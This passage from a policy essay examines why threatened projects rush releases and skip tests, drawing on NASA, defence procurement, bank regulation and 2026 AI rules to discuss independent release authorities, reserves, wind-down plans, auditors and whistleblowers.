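Staw and Ross had recommended reassuring managers so that they would feel free to give up. In this experiment, reassurance made the responsible managers more likely to carry on. Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep the original manager and describe bad results harshly.

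That advice is risky on a dangerous project because harsh reactions in a real organisation teach people to hide problems, whereas the experiment gave everyone accurate information. The choices were also worded differently for the two kinds of feedback, which may explain part of the result. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) reports a gentler method, which is to describe a project from the start as a set of options that the firm can later take up or drop. People who had seen this description took later bad news more seriously, and it was then better to keep the original decision-maker.

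Denver changed its plans for its new airport's baggage system without changing the decision-maker. The airport could not open because the automated system jammed and damaged bags. A demonstration for reporters in spring 1994 left bags torn and clothes scattered. In August, Mayor Wellington Webb, who had been in office when the city signed the baggage contract, ordered a conventional backup system. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article by Keil and Montealegre, counts both redirecting a project in this way and abandoning it as de-escalation. Webb had outside consultants to assess the automated system, and he had a backup that would let the airport open.

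A badly written stopping rule can cause the problem it should prevent. "Cancel the project unless it flies by June" threatens cancellation on a set date, and one good demonstration would remove the threat. The release model predicts the most rushing in this situation. A rule based on safety results, such as redesigning a capsule if more than one thruster fails, doesn't reward haste. But a team close to the limit may misreport its results, since people in goal-setting experiments behaved less ethically when they fell short of a goal. Someone outside the team should therefore do the measuring.

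### Release authorities with their own budgets

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, before the accident, the shuttle program bought its safety services from NASA's centres, and that NASA expected one safety chief in Houston to assess his own activities independently. In 1990, GAO had called for NASA's safety staff to be funded centrally.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, paid by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check separately that a shuttle was ready to launch. Shuttle managers could not then have chosen the weaker label for the STS-112 foam loss themselves. Warwick quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". In SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident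 Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, Board chairman Harold Gehman warned against relying on senior managers to step in once cost and schedule pressures returned.

NASA first gave this authority to individual experts, called warrant holders, and paid them from a headquarters pool. They had the same standing as program managers on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements between them. In early 2006 NASA's new head, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the ordinary engineering departments at its centres. The engineers still did not answer to program managers, but some of them now worked on the projects they judged.

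That summer NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off part of the tank. Griffin launched anyway. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. Because the crew had this refuge, the two officials did not press their objection. Discovery landed safely. The decision process was still an improvement on Columbia's last flight, when the safety staff were largely silent, because everyone knew about the objection and one named person took responsibility for overruling it.

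The Pentagon's testing office, which Congress created in 1983, works on a similar principle. Its director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and must report to the defense secretary and Congress before a major program can go into full-rate production. The unfavorable report on the V-22 reached them this way, weeks before the planned production decision. But the director cannot veto production, and the office depends on the department it assesses. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

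Independent reviewers also tend to know less than the team. The Board wrote that when safety staff challenged the shuttle program, the program "almost always has more information and analytic capability". NASA had technical authorities when it prepared Starliner's crewed flight, but Astronomy reported that the agency still knew too little about the capsule. A useful release authority needs its own engineers and direct access to test data. Both cost money on every project, including the many that would never have been rushed.

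### Paying for failed tests and spare time

A funder can promise that a failed test will not reduce the project's budget. Managers would then have less reason to put off difficult tests, as GAO found managers of weapons programs had done. The funder could still cancel the project, but only at a review after the tests.

Some evidence from medical research suggests that people attempt harder projects when a failure doesn't end their funding. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists with similar records and different funders. One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which makes long awards and tolerates early failure, and the other by ordinary government grants with shorter terms. The Hughes scientists produced many more highly cited papers, but also more flops. The study doesn't show whether they reported failures more honestly,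 which matters more for safety.

A funder that tolerates failed tests may get more honest reports, but the team may be less willing to act on them, since reassured managers in Barton's experiment were more likely to continue a losing project. This is a reason to have someone outside the team decide what a failed test means.

Schedule reserve lets a team fix a fault without asking for a new date. Suppose a project has five tests left, each with a 30% chance of revealing a problem that takes two months to fix. With no reserve, the team has a 17% chance of finishing every test and repair on time. With four months in reserve, enough for two problems, it has an 84% chance. A team without a reserve can expect from the start to miss the date or skip a test or repair.

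Funders often see reserves as padding, and the Navy removed them from development budgets such as the V-22's. The funders are partly right, because managers can use spare time for new features or let routine work fill it. One answer is to let someone outside the project control part of the reserve and release it only to fix faults that tests have found.

### Preparing for the end of a project

Bank regulators have long dealt with failing organisations that gamble with other people's money. After the thrift crisis, Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring *prompt corrective action*, which means regulators must impose stricter limits on a bank as it loses capital, the owners' stake that absorbs losses. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, regulators generally have 90 days to take control of it.

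Prompt corrective action is meant to take effect while a bank's owners still have something to lose. In the earlier example of a thrift that owed $100 million, the owners gained from a bad property loan because they had nothing left. They would have found the loan unattractive with more than $10 million of their own at stake, but would still have taken it with only $2 million. A rule that closes a bank when its capital falls to 2% can therefore come too late to stop a gamble of this size, although limits on growth that apply earlier might. GAO reported in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble.

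Large banks must also write *resolution plans*, or living wills, that explain how they could fail without a public rescue. In 2016 US regulators judged the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible. The deposit insurer, the FDIC, can keep a failed bank running temporarily. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC reopened it after the weekend and offered its staff 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay.

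An orderly wind-down of an AI project would need similar preparation:

- Money in a separate account to pay safety and security staff for several months after the funding stops.
- A custodian for the model's weights, or a reliable way to delete every copy.
- Enough notice for users to move to another system, especially hospitals and other organisations that depend on the model.
- An archive of test results and incident reports that a buyer or regulator can read.
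- Severance pay or other jobs for the staff, on condition that they complete the handover.

Bankruptcy could interfere with such a plan. The court has to recover money for creditors, and the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it put its customers' data up for sale, and more than two dozen states went to court over the sale. A developer would probably need to place the weights under a custodian's control long before it ran out of money.

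Regulators could also copy prompt corrective action. For example, a developer with less than a year's cash might have to show that it can pay for the rest of its safety schedule. Cash is easier to measure than danger, but news that a company had fallen below the threshold could frighten off investors and customers, and so cause the closure that everyone feared.

### The cost of weakening the threat

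The threat of cancellation exists for a good reason. The auditors' survey suggested that many software projects already go on for too long. When managers expect someone to cover any overspending, which economists call a *soft budget constraint*, they have less reason to control costs. Regulators who let insolvent thrifts stay open in the 1980s gave them time to lose more money. Funders who promise too much protection could prevent some early releases but waste far more money on projects that nobody needs.

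A funder can promise to pay for the tests even if it cancels the project. In the release model's example, an early release caused an average harm of 100. Suppose that finishing the tests costs 10, and that without the promise the funder would cancel the project before they were finished 60% of the time. The promise then wastes about 6 on average. That is well worth it if every threatened team would otherwise release early. If only one in 20 would, the promise prevents an average harm of 5, which is less than it wastes.

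Compensating staff has a different drawback. In the same example, a payment of 67 on cancellation removed the team's gain from an early release, but left the team only 33 to gain from success. People might work less hard, or care less whether the project deserved to continue. The funder can limit this problem by paying for complete and honest test records, whatever they show.

### AI rules in December 2026

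The rules for AI releases cover publishing plans and reporting risks in much more detail than what happens when a developer runs short of money.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement | If the developer is in financial trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Duties continue |
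| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Detailed steps for meeting those duties | Company can leave the code but not the law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Main duties depend on annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar revenue threshold |
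| US government access before release | Voluntary | Let the government test leading models | No special provision |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, board oversight | No penalty for stopping |

The EU's rules are the strictest. They presume that a model poses a *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine does little to deter a company that is about to go bankrupt, because the Commission may have to wait for payment along with the other creditors. But the Commission can also order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, which works even if the company has no money.

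Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU code promise to give the people managing severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. This promise comes closest to protecting a safety schedule from a cash shortage, although the code doesn't require companies to set the money aside.

The main duties in California's law apply to developers that train very large models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. A developer whose sales collapse can drop below that threshold, and one that spends billions on a powerful model before selling anything may never reach it. A covered company must follow its own published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could legally shorten its safety schedule this way, and OpenAI's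 framework already has an exception about rivals. An earlier version of New York's law would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, although an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice, because the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that month. A company can't easily ignore the threat of export controls, but officials don't have to explain in advance what would trigger them.

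OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the government's AI task force and the companies set them for four of its goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

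By December 31 each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House has considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, the Accord has no binding rules, so a company that ran out of money could dismiss its auditor without breaking one.

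### Auditors and whistleblowers

An outside auditor helps only if it is willing to report a weakened test. Mills described a "trust gap" around AI evaluators, because some have close ties to the industry and the field shares a small pool of investors and funders. An auditor that depends on one developer's fees also has a reason to keep that developer in business, the same conflict the shuttle's safety staff had.

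An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, payment alone may not explain the result. AI auditing is also harder, since there is no agreed measurement to repeat. But the White House Accord has each company hire its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

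Auditors also need to see how a developer uses its models internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan of GovAI that companies' published tests may not represent this use. Chan and a colleague had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. This collaboration shows how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the industry, though it doesn't discredit the warning, which is critical of both companies.

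Employees can report shortcuts that auditors miss. California's law protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But the Californian protection concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who complained about a rushed test for an ordinary fault might not be protected.

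A ban on retaliation also protects an engineer less on a threatened project, because a report could close the project and eliminate the jobs of the engineer and all their colleagues. Rewards for reporting might help. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. But rewards can encourage weak or malicious claims, and an unsafe release may not produce any money to share. Someone must also act on the report. Keil and Mähring write that the FBI removed an internal whistleblower from its failing case-file project in 2004 and cancelled the project only the next year, after spending $170 million.

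### When a new rule causes a rush

A safety rule can encourage people to release early if it has a known start date and exempts anything already on the market. Suppose that a project needs two more months of tests, and that a new rule starting in just over a month will add six months of reviews. The team can release after one month if it skips the second month of tests, but must wait eight months if it finishes them, so the second month of testing delays release by seven months.

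The effect is worse for a threatened project. If the funder has a 5% chance of cancelling in any month, then without the rule the team faces about a 10% chance of cancellation before release. With the rule, that chance is 34% if the team finishes its tests and 5% if it hurries.

People in other fields have also acted early to avoid a coming rule. Stricter US pollution limits for new diesel truck engines began in 2007. Sales of the heaviest trucks reached about 284,000 in 2006 and fell to about 151,000 the next year, although weaker demand for freight explains some of the drop. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) found that landowners in North Carolina cut their trees earlier if they lived near colonies of a protected woodpecker, whose arrival would have restricted logging. Medical devices are closer to the problem of early release. Before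 the EU tightened its rules for them, many manufacturers renewed their old certificates so they could keep selling existing devices for several more years. But buying an old engine or renewing a certificate is different from cutting a test short, and these examples can't show how often a new rule causes that.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer releasing a model early to avoid a rule, though the EU gave developers a good opportunity in 2025. Models on the market before August 2 that year got two extra years, until August 2027, to comply with the AI Act. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. Both companies had already agreed to follow the EU code, so the extra time may have mattered little to them. A company with less money and no plans to comply might have released its model before the deadline.

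Developers have even less reason to rush releases before New York's January 1 start date, because large developers already have similar duties in California. Lawmakers can reduce the incentive further by applying a rule to every model still in use, whatever its release date. That would be hard on developers who followed the old rules, and it could force them to withdraw systems that people rely on. A grace period of a few months for all models would reduce these harms without rewarding early release.
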